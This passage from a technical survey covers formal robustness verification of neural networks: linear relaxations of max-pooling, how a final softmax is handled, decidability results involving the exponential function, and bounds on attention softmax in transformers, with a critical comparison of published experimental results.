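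The published proof misses this because it assumes that halving the inputs from their upper bounds also halves the plane's height, which is true only of planes without a constant term. The team also measured volumes on random blocks of ReLUs and pools and found the smallest average for MaxLin, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. MaxLin's advantage is easier to explain for sigmoid activations, because their upper bounding lines generally do not map the middle of the input interval to the middle of the output interval, and MaxLin's smaller coefficients pass on less of the resulting error.

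### Why a tighter layer may give a looser margin

The final step of back-substitution evaluates a linear bound at the worst corner of the perturbation set. The result therefore depends on how a plane combines with the rest of the network, and the plane's height at the centre is a poor guide to it.

The hidden values of the running example at ε = 0.5 show this clearly. Both lie in [0, 2]. The upper plane is the constant 2 for MaxLin, a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁ for Ti-Lin and 1 + (a₁ + a₂)/2 = 1 + x₁ for CNN-Cert. All three have height 2 at the centre and therefore the same volume. Now suppose that p raises the logit of a rival class, so that the margin contains −p. These are the lower bounds that the planes give for two possible margins:

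| Margin | True minimum | MaxLin | Ti-Lin | CNN-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 − p | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 2x₁ + 0.2 − p | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

MaxLin proves the first margin positive but fails on the second, and Ti-Lin does the reverse. In the second margin, Ti-Lin's 2x₁ cancels the same term elsewhere in the network, which MaxLin's constant cannot do. A linear program with both planes proves both margins positive.

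The Ti-Lin paper proves that a neuron-wise tightest bound remains the best through one further layer, but not through the whole network. It also cites earlier work on a method called Newise, which defines network-wise tightest bounds as those that give the best final result over the perturbation set. Newise could construct such bounds only for monotonic networks, such as those with no negative weights, and only for smooth activation functions.

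There is also experimental evidence that a smaller volume can make verification worse. Xiao and colleagues tested PointNet, which pools over all the points in a cloud, on 3D shapes at ε = 0.005. With 64 points, MaxLin certified 47.7% of the shapes, 3DCertify 40.7%, Ti-Lin 36.0% and DeepPoly 32.6%. With 128 points, Ti-Lin certified 2.3%, fewer than DeepPoly's 4.5%, even though DeepPoly's upper bound is a constant whenever it is uncertain which input is largest.

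All the planes so far treat the pool's inputs as if they varied independently. As with the MILP encoding, bounding their differences gives a tighter result. In the example, a₂ − a₁ lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle's upper line for p = a₁ + ReLU(a₂ − a₁) gives

p ≤ (a₁ + a₂)/2 + 0.5 = x₁ + 0.5.

This single plane proves both margins in the table. The improvement requires a separate back-substitution for each difference, which takes a lot of computation in a layer with thousands of pools.

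### Measured gains from better planes

The published measurements date from 2022 to 2024, and each comes from a team testing its own method against competing methods. Most figures are certified radii averaged over only ten images per network.

Xiao and colleagues tested Ti-Lin in 2022 on 13 convolutional networks with ReLUs and max-pooling, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For perturbation sets that limit the change to each pixel separately, Ti-Lin's radii were 37% to 114% larger than CNN-Cert's and 8% to 26% larger than DeepPoly's. The largest gain over CNN-Cert, 235.54%, was for a perturbation set that limits the sum of the changes. All the methods ran in the same framework and took about the same time.

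The MaxLin experiments of 2024 used many of the same networks. MaxLin's greatest advantage was on an MNIST network with five layers and 52,872 neurons, where its average radius was 0.0271, which is 110.60% larger than CNN-Cert's (0.0129) and 49.26% larger than Ti-Lin's (0.0182). The search for a radius took about eight minutes per image with MaxLin and slightly longer with CNN-Cert. On a Tiny ImageNet network with 703,512 neurons, the search took about three hours per image, and MaxLin's radius was only 4% larger than Ti-Lin's.

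The gains over Ti-Lin are questionable, however, because the two papers disagree about Ti-Lin's results. Ten of the networks appear in both papers, with identical figures for CNN-Cert, which suggests that the images were the same too. The figures for Ti-Lin are much lower in the later paper. These are the average radii for five of the ten:

| Network | CNN-Cert, both papers | Ti-Lin, 2022 paper | Ti-Lin, 2024 paper | MaxLin, 2024 paper |
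|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0132 | 0.0257 | 0.0184 | 0.0208 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0238 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 0.0065 | 0.0138 | 0.0093 | 0.0129 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.00108 | 0.00190 | 0.00129 | 0.00147 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.00056 | 0.00106 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 |

Using the 2022 figures, Ti-Lin beats MaxLin on seven of the ten networks, and MaxLin's lead on the five-layer MNIST network shrinks from 49% to 14%. The results may differ because the experiments bounded the ReLUs differently. The later paper used DeepPoly's ReLU bounds for every method so that the methods would differ only in how they handled the max-pooling layers.

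Xiao and colleagues also compared MaxLin with DeepPoly and 3DCertify on 11 networks in another framework, ERAN. On one MNIST network, MaxLin's radius was 62% larger than DeepPoly's and 40% larger than 3DCertify's. On the other ten, its radius was 14% to 35% larger than DeepPoly's, but between 1% smaller and 6% larger than 3DCertify's. MaxLin's main benefit over 3DCertify is therefore speed, as it was up to 5.13 times as fast.

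### CAPM

CAPM (Bai et al., 2024) rewrites each max-pool as a running maximum and relaxes the resulting ReLUs. The running maximum starts from 0, which is safe because the pool's inputs are ReLU outputs and so cannot be negative.

The slope of a ReLU's lower line now determines the weights of the average. In the two-input example, p = a₁ + ReLU(a₂ − a₁), and a lower line of slope α gives

p ≥ (1 − α)a₁ + αa₂.

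A slope of ½ therefore gives the equal average that proves robustness. The upper plane is weaker because CAPM saves time by computing the range of each difference from the separate ranges of the two values, which gives [−2, 2] for a₂ − a₁ instead of [−1, 1]. The triangle's upper line then gives 1 + (a₁ + a₂)/2, the same plane as CNN-Cert's.

CAPM, a dual method by Bai and colleagues, extends an earlier dual method for ReLU networks to pooling, padding and strided convolutions. The earlier method computes a valid bound on the margin in a single backward pass, much like the one used in training. CAPM's running time is proportional to W²NK, where W is the width of the widest layer, N the number of neurons and K the size of a pool. It hardly depends on ε, because a larger perturbation set doesn't change the size of the dual problem.

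They compared CAPM with DeepPoly and with PRIMA, which bounds groups of neurons jointly. They added max-pooling to three standard network designs and tested 100 images for each. These are some of the MNIST results, with the share of correctly classified images that each method proved robust and its average time per image:

| Network and training | ε | CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
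| Small, ordinary | 0.03 | 65%; 1.1 s | 40%; 9.5 s | 79%; 230 s |
| Small, on PGD attacks | 0.03 | 97%; 1.2 s | 91%; 6.8 s | 97%; 25 s |
| Small, on PGD attacks | 0.04 | 84%; 2.0 s | 53%; 8.2 s | 85%; 150 s |
| Medium, ordinary | 0.01 | 93%; 4.7 s | 95%; 11 s | 96%; 15 s |
| Large, ordinary | 0.01 | 73%; 338 s | 86%; 1,493 s | 86%; 5,560 s |

PRIMA proved robustness for at least as many images as CAPM in all nine MNIST settings but took between 3 and about 200 times as long. On the large network, even DeepPoly proved robustness for more images than CAPM.

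CAPM did better on colour images. On the small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.0024, it verified 87.5% of the images, compared with 26% for PRIMA and 25% for DeepPoly. On the large network, which has about 2.5 million parameters, it verified 98% of the images at ε = 0.0006, compared with 76% for PRIMA and 73% for DeepPoly. PRIMA took 6.5 days to process 100 images and DeepPoly took three days, while CAPM was about 40 times as fast as PRIMA and 20 times as fast as DeepPoly. The team ran all the experiments on a 14-core processor with software it configured itself, so the exact speed ratios may not hold elsewhere.

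### Linking pools to other neurons

PRIMA's advantage on MNIST comes from its multi-neuron constraints, but their number can grow exponentially with how many neurons are constrained together. The later verifier MN-BaB is complete because it combines these constraints with branch and bound.

Xiao and colleagues compared MaxLin with MN-BaB, α,β-CROWN and ERAN's multi-neuron mode on a CIFAR-10 network with max-pooling, for ε between 0.0007 and 0.0011. MaxLin certified up to 9.1 percentage points more images than MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN, and up to 3.0 more than ERAN. It was up to 14 times as fast as MN-BaB, 97 times as fast as α,β-CROWN and 24 times as fast as ERAN. When MaxLin also used multi-neuron constraints for the ReLUs, its lead in certified images rose to as much as 15.2 points, but it then took about as long as MN-BaB. These leads probably amount to at most five images, because all the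 reported differences are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the network classified only about 33 of the 100 test images correctly.

Bai and colleagues' comparison with α,β-CROWN is even weaker. On pooled networks, its branch and bound needed more than 13 GB of GPU memory or over five minutes per image, so they counted every image that required branching as unverified. Across nine MNIST settings, the resulting verified rates were 0% to 37% for α,β-CROWN and 66% to 97% for CAPM. The α,β-CROWN figures reflect its initial bounds under one configuration, not what the complete verifier could prove with more memory and time.

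Shmuel and Katz's less computationally intensive method links only a few selected neurons. It could in principle link the inputs of a max-pooling unit when it is uncertain which input is largest. They did not test the method on networks with max-pooling, so it is unknown whether it would help there.

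## Softmax in the output layer

A final softmax layer turns the logits y₁, …, yₙ into the probabilities pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y₁) + … + exp(yₙ)). The exact encodings for ReLU and max-pooling cannot express this layer, because the exponential function is not piecewise linear. Most verifiers check the logits instead, as Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. Checking the logits gives the same result when the property concerns only the predicted class.

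### Deleting the final softmax

All the probabilities have the same denominator, so

pᵢ − pⱼ = (exp(yᵢ) − exp(yⱼ)) / (exp(y₁) + … + exp(yₙ)).

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, including ties, because it applies the strictly increasing exponential function to each logit and divides the results by the same positive sum. An input is therefore a counterexample for the network with the softmax if and only if it is one for the network without it. A verifier that is complete for the remaining layers stays complete when the softmax is deleted before verification.

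The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real software rounds, which can turn distinct logits into equal probabilities. In the running example, class B has the logit 0.3. Suppose class A's logit is the next larger 32-bit number, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ higher. Software usually subtracts the largest logit from all of them before computing the exponentials, to avoid overflow. The exponentials are then 1 for class A and about 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁸ for class B, which also rounds to 1. Both classes get a probability of 0.5, and the program typically returns whichever comes first in its list, even though class A has the larger logit. Unlikely classes can also tie, since any logit more than about 104 below the largest gives a 32-bit probability of 0. Developers can avoid these ties by reading the predicted class from the logits, although rounding in earlier layers can still change the logits.

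### Properties that depend on the probabilities

Verification has to include the softmax if the property concerns the network's confidence, meaning its largest probability. A user might require a minimum confidence throughout the perturbation set, limit how much any probability may change, or require robustness only where the network is confident.

For a minimum confidence τ in the original class k, divide the numerator and denominator of p_k by exp(y_k):

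p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(yⱼ − y_k)), where the sum runs over the other classes j.

The requirement p_k ≥ τ is therefore equivalent to

Σ exp(yⱼ − y_k) ≤ 1/τ − 1.

With two classes, the sum has one term, and taking logarithms gives the linear constraint y_k − yⱼ ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Setting a minimum confidence therefore only raises the required margin. In the running example at ε = 0.5, the smallest margin is 0.2, so the lowest confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55. The network meets a threshold of 0.54, which requires a margin of 0.16, but not one of 0.6, which requires 0.41. The 0.6 threshold fails at (0.5, 0), although the network still predicts class A there.

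With three or more classes, the constraint is nonlinear because the rivals share the remaining probability. For τ = 0.5 and three classes, the two exponentials may add up to at most 1. If one rival is far behind, the other may come level with class k. If the two rivals tie, both must trail by at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The margin m alone gives only a range:

1/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−m)) ≤ p_k ≤ 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

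For ten classes and τ = 0.9, the property holds if the smallest margin is at least 4.39 and fails if it is below 2.20. Between these values, the verifier must also use the other logits.

Because the probability at the original input is a known constant, a limit on how far a probability may move sets both a minimum and a maximum for it. In the example, class A starts at 0.67. For ε = 0.5, its probability can fall to 0.55 or rise to 0.85, which it reaches at (1.5, 0.5), where p = 2. A limit of 0.15 therefore fails, because the network's confidence in class A can rise by 0.18.

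Ignoring low-confidence predictions can make a robustness property much weaker than it sounds. At ε = 0.8 the running example is not robust, because the network predicts class B at (0.2, 0). But p is never negative, so the probability of class B never exceeds 1/(1 + exp(−0.3)), or about 0.57. A property that counts only counterexamples with a confidence above 0.6 would therefore hold for every ε.

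Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. Tripling every logit leaves all predictions unchanged but raises the lowest confidence at ε = 0.5 from 0.55 to 0.65, so the network would then meet the threshold of 0.6.

### Completeness when exponentials remain

The linear programs used in complete verification of ReLU networks have exact solutions in fractions, whereas softmax involves exponentials. A computer can calculate exp(0.2) to any number of digits, but digits alone can never confirm that two quantities are exactly equal. If a confidence exactly equalled its threshold, a program that kept calculating digits until it found a difference would never stop.

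A verifier can still check a minimum confidence when the softmax comes last, after ReLU and max-pooling layers, and all the numbers in the query are rational. Fixing every ReLU phase and the largest input of every pool confines x to a region with flat sides on which each logit is affine. The sum Σ exp(yⱼ − y_k) is convex there, so it is largest at a corner of the region. In the running example, the worst input (0.5, 0) is a corner of the region where a₁ ≥ a₂, though not of the whole square. There are finitely many corners, all with rational coordinates, so the verifier only has to compare sums of exponentials of rational numbers with the rational number 1/τ − 1.

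Such a comparison can tie only when all the logits are equal, in which case the confidence is 1/n. If q is a common denominator of the logit differences, the exponential of each difference is an integer power of e^(1/q). A tie would therefore make e^(1/q) a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, which Kojelis and Lutz (2026) state in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, rules this out, so computing enough digits always settles the comparison. This argument proves that a complete verifier exists, but not that one is practical, because the number of regions can grow exponentially.

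Exponentials inside the network are harder to handle. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied networks with rational weights and no activation function in the output layer. The hidden layers may use ReLU, the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), tanh, and NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1). They proved that an algorithm can decide every verification query about these networks if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski posed the problem of deciding these statements in the 1950s, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists its status as unknown.

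One direction of the proof translates the activation functions into equations in exp. For example, y = σ(x) becomes (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x), so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify the networks. The same translation works for softmax.

The other direction has to build multiplication and exponentials out of the four activation functions. Isac and colleagues start with the logarithm. For x ≥ 1, ln x is NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, it is

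σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

A query can express an inverse function by requiring a neuron's output to be x and taking its input as the result. Logarithms then give products of positive numbers, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. Tarski's problem also covers statements with "for every", whereas a verification query can express only that a suitable input exists. The team closed this gap with a result by Macintyre and Wilkie, who had shown that it is enough to decide existence statements about the function exp(1/(1 + x²)).

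The theorem does not show that verification is undecidable. It also does not show that verifying networks with only sigmoids, or ReLU networks with a final softmax, is as hard as Tarski's problem, because the theorem's second direction needs NLReLU. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that verification is decidable for networks with a single hidden sigmoid layer.

Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that Tarski's problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true, and *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof. The conjecture states that if no linear equation with rational coefficients links the numbers z₁, …, zₙ, then among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n are not linked by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. This would rule out many unexpected equations between expressions with exponentials.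 Kojelis and Lutz still described the conjecture as unsolved in October 2026.

Verification becomes easier in principle if the verifier may answer either way whenever the true value is within a small tolerance of the threshold. Isac and colleagues show how to turn any query with linear conditions on the outputs into the question of whether one output can reach zero. They cite a proof that, with a tolerance, this question is NP-complete for activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives a similar result for smooth activation functions in general. It also cites Wurm's proof that exact verification is ∃ℝ-hard for several functions related to the exponential, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. A tolerance therefore makes the worst case for these networks comparable to that for ReLU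 networks.

### Linear relaxations of the exponentials

An incomplete verifier can bound the confidence without solving for it exactly. The simplest bound uses the largest value uⱼ that each difference yⱼ − y_k can take. Wei and colleagues give it as

p_k ≥ 1/(1 + Σ exp(uⱼ)).

A lower bound on softmax confidence computed from separate bounds on the logit differences is exact for two classes if the bound on the difference is exact. With more classes, it combines worst cases that may not occur together, as interval arithmetic does. Suppose three classes have the logits 2, x and −x, where x lies in [−1, 1], and the first class is the predicted one. The differences x − 2 and −x − 2 can each reach −1, so the bound is 1/(1 + 2exp(−1)), or 0.576. But they cannot both reach −1 for the same x, and the true minimum confidence is 0.705, which occurs at x = 1 and at x = −1.

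Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, keep this dependence by putting the exponentials into a linear program. Their method covers any limit on a weighted sum of probabilities, Σ dⱼpⱼ ≤ D. Multiplying by the softmax denominator gives

Σ (dⱼ − D) exp(yⱼ) ≤ 0.

A minimum confidence τ is the special case in which d_k = 0, every other dⱼ = 1 and D = 1 − τ. The program replaces each exp(yⱼ) with a new variable that must lie above a set of tangents to the exponential curve and below the chord, the straight line between the ends of the curve over the range of yⱼ. It uses the triangle relaxation for ReLUs. The property holds if the largest possible value of the left-hand side is zero or negative.

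In the three-class example, the chord of exp(y) over [−1, 1] is 1.543 + 1.175y. Adding the chords for x and −x cancels x, so the exponentials of the other two classes sum to at most 3.086. Dividing by exp(2) gives 0.418, so the confidence is at least 1/(1 + 0.418) = 0.705, which is the exact minimum. The same cancellation makes linear bounds tighter than interval bounds elsewhere in the network.

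Qin and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 860,000 parameters. They took dⱼ to be the semantic distance between class j and the true class, from the dictionary database WordNet, and limited the expected distance to 0.23. For perturbations of up to 6/255 of the pixel range, the share of images they verified was within 0.9 percentage points of the share that survived their attack, so the relaxation lost very little on this property. Each image took about 3 to 10 seconds.

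However, the property is weak, because a classifier that always gave all ten classes equal probability would satisfy it on every image. The largest distance between any two classes is 0.28, and this classifier's expected distance would be at most 0.225 for every true class.

The relaxation is looser for properties that multiply probabilities. One such property limits the expected error in the sum of several handwritten digits. With perturbations of 2/255, the gap between the share of inputs verified and the share for which no attack found a violation grew from 4.2 percentage points for two digits to 14.1 for three and 26.1 for four. Another property requires the output to have an entropy of at least 0.1, so that the network is never completely certain. Its gap was 19.9 points at 2/255 and almost 44 at 6/255. For the inputs in these gaps, the method cannot determine whether the network violates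 the property or the relaxation is too coarse.

### Confidence-based robustness for all inputs

Requiring local robustness at every input is too strict, because any network that predicts more than one class over a continuous range of inputs has a decision boundary, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) exempt low-confidence predictions from the requirement. Their property requires that if the network's confidence at any input x exceeds κ, it assigns the same class to every input x′ whose coordinates differ from those of x by no more than set tolerances.

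The running example has this property for a tolerance of 0.2 and κ = 0.6. Changing both coordinates by up to 0.2 changes p by at most 0.4. If class B scores at least as high as class A at x′, then p is at most 0.3 at x′ and at most 0.7 at x, so the confidence in class A at x is at most 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), just under 0.6. The confidence in class B never reaches 0.6, so no other case needs checking.

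To verify the property, Athavale and colleagues encode two copies of the network in Marabou, one for each input. The confidence at x now varies with x, so the softmax has to stay. They bound it with the sigmoid of the margin, using the same two limits as above:

σ(m − ln(n − 1)) ≤ p_k ≤ σ(m).

The printed lower bound adds ln(n − 1) instead of subtracting it, but the paper's error calculation uses the correct sign. Marabou is guaranteed to terminate only on piecewise-linear functions, so the paper replaces the sigmoid with 35 line segments, accurate to δ = 0.005, and combines them with maximum and minimum operations.

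Their approximate confidence is the lower bound. With t = exp(−m), it differs from the upper bound by

1/(1 + t) − 1/(1 + (n − 1)t),

which is largest at t = 1/√(n − 1). The error is therefore at most (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ. Without the small 2δ term, this is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold κ, the verifier must search for counterexamples with an approximate confidence above κ minus this error. The guarantee also requires an approximate confidence above one half. Athavale and colleagues limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

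They tested it on fully connected networks with up to 50 neurons. On the German Credit dataset, which has two classes of credit risk, Marabou found counterexamples for confidence thresholds below 0.7. A binary search showed in 45 seconds that the network was robust above 0.75. Two other two-class networks, trained on census incomes and law school records, passed at thresholds above 0.5 within 50 seconds. A two-class network's confidence is never below 50%, so thresholds just above 0.5 exempt very few inputs. These networks may have passed because they give nearly all inputs the same label.

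The same method can test fairness by requiring x and x′ to differ in a sensitive attribute. For a three-class network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants reoffend, Marabou found two inputs with different ethnicities and different predictions. The actual confidence was 0.969, so the network is unfair at every lower confidence threshold. Athavale and colleagues report that a search of almost three hours showed the network to be fair above 0.999.

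Their theorem does not support that second result. To certify 0.999 with their correction of 0.171, Marabou would have to search for pairs with an approximate confidence above 0.828. This search would have returned a counterexample, because the pair Marabou had already found has an approximate confidence above 0.9.

The certificate might still hold with a smaller correction, because the error of 0.17 occurs only when the confidence is between about 0.41 and 0.59. With three classes and a real confidence of 0.999, the sigmoid lower bound is at least 0.998. The line segments would then be the main source of error, and using more of them would reduce it.

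## Softmax inside the network

Transformers, the networks behind language models, apply softmax before the output, in their attention layers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and represents each as a list of numbers. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, all affine functions of that list. The score sᵢⱼ is the dot product of token i's query and token j's key, divided by a constant. A softmax turns token i's scores into weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the layer's output for token i is Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, the weighted average of the values vⱼ.

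A verifier can remove a final softmax because the class depends only on the order of the logits, but it can't do the same in attention, where the size of each weight matters. For example, if the values are 0 and 1, the scores (1, 0) give an output of 0.27 and the scores (2, 0) give 0.12. The scores are in the same order, but a later neuron with a threshold of 0.2 would respond differently to the two outputs. The values also change with the input, so the verifier has to bound the products of weights and values as well as the softmax. Exact methods offer little help, partly because nobody knows whether complete verification with exponentials is possible in general.

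A small change to the running example makes it a simple attention layer. Replace the max-pooling by

p = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, where (w₁, w₂) = softmax(a₁, a₂),

so that the hidden values serve as both scores and values. For ε = 0.5, this works out to p = x₁ + x₂ tanh(x₂). The second term is never negative, so the smallest p is 0.5, at (0.5, 0). The smallest margin is 0.2, as it was with max-pooling.

### Bounding the softmax step by step

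Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first robustness verifier for transformers. They extended bound propagation to attention by giving every nonlinear step its own linear bounds. For the softmax, it helps to write the first weight in the same form as the confidence in the output layer:

w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(s_K − s₁)),

where K is the number of tokens. As in the output layer, a chord bounds each exponential from above and a tangent bounds it from below. Adding these lines gives linear bounds on the denominator, and a second chord and tangent then bound its reciprocal.

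Each step adds its own error. Wei and colleagues reduced the loss by keeping the curves wherever a convex optimiser can handle them. Such an optimiser accepts any convex lower bound and any concave upper bound, so the sum of exponentials, which is convex, can serve as its own lower bound. They also derived a second pair of bounds from the logarithm of the weight,

ln w₁ = −ln(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(s_K − s₁)).

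The right-hand side is concave, so it needs no relaxation from above. Replacing the outer exponential with a chord then gives an upper bound on w₁.

With two tokens whose score difference s₂ − s₁ lies in [−2, 2], the formulas give these bounds at the midpoint, where the true weight is 0.5:

| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constants for the whole range | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear at every step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
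| Convex, from the sum and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Convex, from the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The stepwise upper bound is worse here than a constant. Wei and colleagues found the same on random inputs with more tokens, where the stepwise bound's average error was in some settings at least ten times that of the constant. They proved that the logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the other convex upper bound. Their proof for the lower bounds covers only two tokens, and with more tokens either lower bound can be tighter.

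Bound propagation needs linear bounds, so for transformers they used the tangent planes to the new bounds at the midpoints of the score ranges. A tangent plane to a convex lower bound stays below it, so it is also a valid lower bound. This linearises the softmax once, after its steps have been combined. On a medium-sized MNIST network with attention, the share of images certified at ε = 5/256 rose from 30.0% with the stepwise bounds to 71.6% with the best new ones. On a larger network it rose from 13.0% to 41.2%. A transformer trained on movie reviews gained at most 2.2 percentage points, perhaps because the softmax was not the main source of error there.

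The convex bounds also apply to ensembles, which also need the softmax because they average the probabilities of several networks. For five MNIST networks and ε = 4/256, Wei and colleagues bounded the average negative log-likelihood, a penalty for giving the true class a low probability. It was 0.105 without perturbation. The upper bound on the worst case fell only from 0.726 to 0.690, while the time per image rose from 11 to 92 seconds with a general-purpose solver.

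### The exact minimum over a box of scores

All these methods bound the individual weights first and only then combine them with the values. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, instead solve for the combination that the verifier needs. Suppose earlier layers have given each score a range [ℓⱼ, uⱼ], and bound propagation from the output has given each weight a fixed coefficient cⱼ. The task is to minimise

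F(s) = Σ cⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

over all scores in their ranges.

With three tokens, coefficients 0, 1 and 2, and all scores in [0, 1], each weight can be as low as 1/(1 + 2e) ≈ 0.155. Bounding the weights separately therefore gives F ≥ (1 + 2)/(1 + 2e) ≈ 0.466. But the three weights cannot all be 0.155, because they add up to 1. The later verifier DeepT includes this condition. Combined with each weight's upper limit of 0.576, it raises the bound to 0.579.

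The exact solution starts by replacing exp(sⱼ) with a positive variable yⱼ between exp(ℓⱼ) and exp(uⱼ). If every variable except yᵢ is fixed, F has the form

(cᵢyᵢ + A) / (yᵢ + D),

where A and D are constants and D is positive. The derivative is (cᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)². Its sign does not depend on yᵢ, so F only rises, only falls or stays constant as yᵢ grows. Starting from any minimum, one can therefore push each score in turn to an end of its range without increasing F. At least one minimum lies at a corner of the box.

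That still leaves 2ᴷ corners. To reduce the number, call the minimum value ρ. Multiplying F ≥ ρ by the positive denominator gives

Σ (cⱼ − ρ)yⱼ ≥ 0

throughout the box, with equality at the minimum. The minimum of F therefore also minimises this sum, whose terms can be minimised one by one. A token with cⱼ < ρ takes its highest score and a token with cⱼ > ρ takes its lowest. If cⱼ = ρ, the term is zero and either end will do. Once the coefficients are sorted from smallest to largest, the answer is always "highest scores for the first m tokens, lowest for the rest". There are only K + 1 choices of m.

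In the example they are:

| m | Scores | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 3/3 = 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3/(e + 2) = 0.636 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (e + 2)/(2e + 1) = 0.733 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 3e/3e = 1 |

The exact minimum is 0.636, compared with 0.466 from separate bounds. Sorting takes most of the time, and running totals then give all K + 1 values in one pass.

No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the separate score ranges can return a higher bound, because some scores in the box attain this one. But the bound is exact only if the scores can vary independently within their ranges, and in a real network they often cannot. If the three scores in the example always rose and fell together, every weight would stay at ⅓ and F would always be 1.

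The verifier also loses precision because the values, which multiply the softmax weights, vary with the input. It replaces each value with its lower bound, which is sound because the weights are never negative. In the attention version of the running example, both hidden values have a lower bound of 0 at ε = 0.5, so the method can prove only p ≥ 0. This bound does not account for the fact that when a₁ falls to 0, a₂ is 1 and receives most of the weight.

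### What the exact solution gains

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this solver into a CROWN-style verifier, Vertex-CROWN, and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. The tokens were square patches of MNIST digits, 16 or 49 to an image. They report the share of correctly classified images that each verifier could certify:

| Task | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
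| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains on the two-digit task are large, but telling 0 from 1 is one of the easiest problems in image classification. With ten digits, Vertex-CROWN verifies almost no images at ε = 0.03. Its average lower bound on the margin is −7.4, which is much better than CROWN's −30.8 but still far below the positive value needed for a proof.

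Networks with more layers after the attention gained less. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, a network with a shortcut connection and a small fully connected part classified 70.8% of the images correctly. At ε = 0.02, CROWN certified 5.6% of all images. Taking the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds for each rival class raised this to 14.0%. On a similar MNIST network, the combination took 1.13 seconds per image, while CROWN alone took 0.11. The exact softmax step took 0.0002 seconds of that 1.13, and computing the score ranges and coefficients took almost all the rest.

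On small synthetic problems, the solver's bounds were tighter than those of Wei and colleagues for every number of tokens from 4 to 128. But at 32 tokens or more, neither method certified any of the 600 cases, and language models routinely process thousands of tokens.

Results against stronger verifiers are more mixed. On one set of 24 small attention problems, Vertex-CROWN certified 15, while α-CROWN and α,β-CROWN's branch and bound certified 12 each. On another set, the counts were 12, 6 and 7 respectively. Vertex-CROWN took less than a tenth of a second per problem, while branch and bound took several minutes and some runs ended in memory or internal errors. On a network with several parallel attention heads and a shortcut connection, α-CROWN did better than Vertex-CROWN at ε = 0.03 (41.0% against 33.7%) but worse at ε = 0.05. α-CROWN's optimised slopes can reduce errors throughout the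 network, whereas Vertex-CROWN removes only the error in the softmax step.

### Bounding the products

Attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. For x in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y], the products (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) and (uₓ − x)(u_y − y) cannot be negative. Multiplying them out gives two planes below xy:

xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓl_y and xy ≥ u_y x + uₓ y − uₓu_y.

Two upper planes can be derived in the same way. The 2020 verifier always used the first lower plane. Both lower planes have the same average distance from xy, which is the smallest possible for any plane below xy.

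As with max-pooling, a small average error does not guarantee a good bound on the margin. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, therefore used gradient ascent to choose the weights in an average of the two planes. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, derived the same family of bounds by writing the larger of the two planes as L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁) and replacing the ReLU with a lower-bounding line of slope α, which gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂.

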